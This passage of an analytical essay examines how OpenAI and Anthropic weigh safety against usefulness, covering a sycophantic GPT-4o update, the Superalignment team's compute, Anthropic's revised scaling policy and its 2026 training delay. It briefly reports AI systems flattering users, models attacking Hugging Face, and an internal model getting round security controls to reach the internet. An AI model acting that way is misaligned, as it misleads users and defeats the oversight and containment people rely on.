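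### Incentives for and against flattery

Commercial pressure contributed to both HH's release and its withdrawal. Good user metrics helped it get past the testers, but its flattery was so obvious that public ridicule made OpenAI withdraw it in less than a week. GG's milder sycophancy did not provoke the same reaction, and GG was also better at maths and coding, so OpenAI kept it. A company can therefore expect the market to punish extreme flattery quickly and to tolerate, or even reward, a moderate amount.

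It is unclear how often this happens. Outsiders know about HH because it failed in public, and an update that made a model slightly more flattering would be much harder to notice. OpenAI also didn't report in either of its two accounts how much HH increased daily use, so outsiders can't compare the company's potential gain with the damage to its reputation. The role of the thumbs signal is uncertain too, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Retraining the same update without the users' ratings would show how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

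## Safety budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its staff had doubts. Whether a company acts on such doubts depends partly on how much usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. Buck Shlegeris calls this amount the safety budget in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*.

### How developers choose safety measures

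The idea of a budget fits two kinds of developer well. One is the "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's aims and beliefs but has strong reasons not to stop. It may believe, for example, that letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. The other cares less about the risks but will make concessions to people who care more, such as valuable employees who might resign. If those employees can choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk most for a given loss of usefulness. Both developers therefore get the most safety for the usefulness they give up.

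A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff behaves differently, because it is trying to satisfy them. Some made-up scores show how much this can matter:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Critics' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Better security for model weights | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Stricter filters on the public chatbot | 5 | 4 | 8 |
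| A published safety report | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A reasonable developer with a budget of 10 points of usefulness would choose monitoring and security, which remove 24 points of risk. A developer that needs 12 points of approval would choose the filters and the report, which reduce usefulness by only 6 points but remove only 5 points of risk. If researchers halved the usefulness lost to monitoring, the first developer could add the report, but the second would change nothing.

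The two accounts predict different behaviour. A reasonable developer adopts effective measures even if no outsider will ever see them. It also spends more on safety when it has a comfortable lead, because further progress is then worth less to it. A developer under outside pressure prefers measures that are easy to explain and check, and presumably loses interest in them when the pressure eases.

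Shlegeris expects both situations to occur. He doubts that a legal limit on risk would make companies choose efficiently, because he expects them to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. No regulator would knowingly accept that, so he would distrust any assessment that showed a company within the limit.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over the four years.

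Fortune reported in May 2024 that nobody had told the team whether this meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. Either way, the promise was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, for instance, the team's share would be:

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
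|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then defended the company's safety record in a joint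 statement, but neither reply explained what had happened to the computing power.

This looks like the behaviour of a developer under outside pressure. A promise of 20% is easy to understand and earns approval at once, but outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it. A reasonable developer in a hurry might also have refused the team's requests if it was short of chips and thought other safety work more urgent. But such a developer would have had little reason to promise a fixed share, since it would want to be free to move computing power to wherever it reduced risk most. Leike and Sutskever were also the sort of employees whose possible resignation should have given them influence, but it evidently did not give them enough.

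### Where companies put safety staff

OpenAI said it ended the team to integrate its work more deeply across the company's research. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work, followed Leike to Anthropic within three months. In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more powerful AI. In September 2025, according to TechCrunch, it moved the roughly 14 people who shaped its models' personality into the larger post-training group to bring them closer to the core work of building models.

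A separate safety team can study problems that no current product has, but executives can cut its resources without delaying any product. Safety staff inside a product team are more likely to see their work used, though the product's deadlines will determine much of what they work on. This may not matter much for a property that customers notice, such as following instructions, because the product team already has a reason to improve it, but the team doesn't have the same reason to study how to control systems that don't exist yet. The choice of arrangement therefore matters most for safety work that doesn't improve the current product or makes it worse.

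No one seems to have systematically compared the two arrangements at AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics that managers used. They also lost contacts and knowledge through frequent reorganisations. This suggests that moving safety staff around does some damage wherever they end up, but the study doesn't establish which arrangement is better.

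At OpenAI, how much authority staff had seems to have mattered more than where in the company they worked. The Superalignment team was separate and nominally had a budget, but others controlled the chips. The staff who thought the GPT-4o update was too eager to please worked close to the product but could not stop it. Seven months earlier, a committee of OpenAI's board had gained the power to delay releases, but such a committee is of little use if no test in the release process would alert it to a problem.

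### Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed this commitment in February 2026.

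Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). A rushed reasonable developer would say this, because it cares about the total risk from everyone's AI, not just its own. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and careless rivals' models have a 10% chance. If a pause cut Anthropic's risk to 3% but let the rivals take the lead and raised theirs to 13%, the total risk would rise from about 15% to 16%.

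The argument could be right, but a company that just didn't want to lose customers could also make it. Anthropic gave no figures like these. It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Semafor quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders can judge these more easily than they could judge whether a model had reached a dangerous level. But a risk report doesn't oblige the company to stop if the risk is high.

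Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some thought that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything any more. That goes too far, but the case shows that a promise is weak if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic anyway postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and make their weights harder to steal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on November 30. He said that no particular incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

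Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes several other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. Over the preceding months, it had moved dozens of people from making its models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and it was transferring more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. This wait is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

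In Leike's terms, the delays are a time-to-deployment tax and the staff transfers a development tax. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this slightly too low and gives larger estimates for waiting periods:

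| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the forecasts assume that the waits continue for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer wait on all frontier companies. The forecast for that wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

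The 42-day pretraining delay postpones danger by only about 5% to 7% of its length, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Another reason is that the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model and slows the process by which one generation helps build the next.

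Anthropic can lose a good part of its lead by releasing a product several weeks late, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as before. The delay is therefore a poor way to postpone danger. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer, so the delay's value depends mostly on what its staff achieve in the six weeks, which nobody outside the company can measure yet.

Amodei argued in his previous essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. The longest estimate of the time his proposed law would gain is five months, less than half of even one year. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.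 He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits.

Some of Anthropic's measures fit the reasonable developer better than the one under pressure. The company reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Outsiders would not have noticed if it had done neither. Moving senior researchers away from capability work also puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race. But outsiders know about these measures only because Anthropic announced them.

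### Competition and antitrust law

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, with these payoffs:

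| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gains one point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A law that fined a racing company 2 points would solve the problem. Racing would then earn 2 instead of 4 against a company that slows, and −1 instead of 1 against one that races, so slowing would always be better.

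A frightening incident can have the same effect as the fine, because it makes a company expect more damage from racing. OpenAI paused model training in July after its models attacked Hugging Face, which Altman said he felt "viscerally". It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Companies do sometimes slow down alone, but only briefly and at times they choose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns of this kind were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies.

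An agreement between the companies could take the place of a law, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei said in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. On September 18, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

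If all the companies slow down together, none of them loses customers to the others, but the customers wait longer for better models, which is why the subscribers are complaining. Whatever the courts decide, the threat of such suits makes private agreements riskier. The alternatives are legislation and the measures, probably small, that a company can take alone without losing too many customers.

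### Investors, customers and staff

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, following a record stock market flotation that raised $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Perhaps investors thought a safety failure would cost the company more than a six-week delay. But the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had been volatile, falling below their issue price the week before, and unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Investors may also have read the essay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

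Over a longer period, investors want growth. In September, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn a return on their share of this spending, the leading developers have to keep improving their models and stop customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves.

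Business customers have so far lost little from the delay, because Anthropic's existing models remain available. But they plan their own products around new releases, and Rojas points out that OpenAI and Google have continued to update their models often. If Anthropic repeatedly extended the delay, some customers would have good reason to leave.

Staff at both companies mostly push for more caution. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic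 said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

These employees have more power than most critics because they are hard to replace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic uses this power. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A safety measure can therefore be useful to the developer even if no customer wants it, because it helps attract staff.

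In Shlegeris's terms, however, this is still outside pressure on the rival, which will copy the practices that candidates mention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Candidates might also never mention dull work, such as fixing thousands of security flaws, even if it greatly reduces risk.

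### Whether the commitments are marketing

Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was not "a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns can't be reconciled with his financial interests, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay the flotation. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that others called the employees' statement virtue signalling, since the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself.

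Amodei responds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not done the right thing. The November delay is hard to dismiss as pure marketing, because the company risked part of its lead and moved people who could have been building products. A sincere safety measure can also be good marketing, and one that both reduces risk and attracts recruits is more likely to last.

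Critics of the employees' statement also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit that suspicion well. He opposes a broad federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with regulations. Companies seeking protection usually want the opposite. His waiting period would also restrict whoever has the most capable models, which is often Anthropic.

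A company with $81 billion of new capital can pay for audits and resident inspectors more easily than a small rival trying to reach the frontier. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as a plan to preserve Anthropic's lead, but any solution to the prisoner's dilemma has to protect companies that slow down from losing to those that don't. The details of a law, especially whether it let a new company catch up with the leaders, would matter more than its supporters' motives.

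### Structure or market conditions

One explanation for these decisions is that a company's structure, including its ownership, its teams and who can block a release, determines whether it puts safety or speed first. Another is that the choice depends on market conditions, and any company in the same position would do much the same.

Anthropic had broadly the same structure and leaders in February, when it gave up its commitment to pause, as in November, when it delayed training, so structure alone can't explain the difference. Market pressure can't easily explain it either, because competition was no weaker in November and the company now had public shareholders as well. The biggest change was in the evidence of danger. In September, Amodei said he had changed his mind about pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Shlegeris's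 model allows for this, since a reasonable developer spends more on safety when it learns that a risk is larger than it thought.

The two companies' similar behaviour is better evidence that market conditions matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have different histories and organise safety work differently, yet both delayed training in the autumn of 2026 and both asked for rules that would bind everyone. The waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a company acting alone. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic has adopted 14, about a sixth to a quarter as long. Part of the difference may be due to caution in a first experiment. The rest is probably because Anthropic thinks it can't wait longer while its rivals don't wait.

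Market conditions seem to limit the size of a safety budget, while a company's structure affects how well it spends that budget and whether it keeps its promises. Competition didn't force OpenAI to leave the Superalignment team unsure what its 20% meant, or prevent the company from writing a test for sycophancy. Giving a team control of its own chips, or a reviewer the power to stop a release, might have changed both outcomes without a larger budget. This conclusion rests on a handful of decisions at two companies, whose executives supplied most of the explanations.

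Anthropic has since given outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, a structural change that could help. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing. The evaluators could still report whether the company used its six weeks as promised. But in January, Anthropic's managers will decide for themselves whether its progress is good enough to start training, and every further week of delay will shrink their lead.
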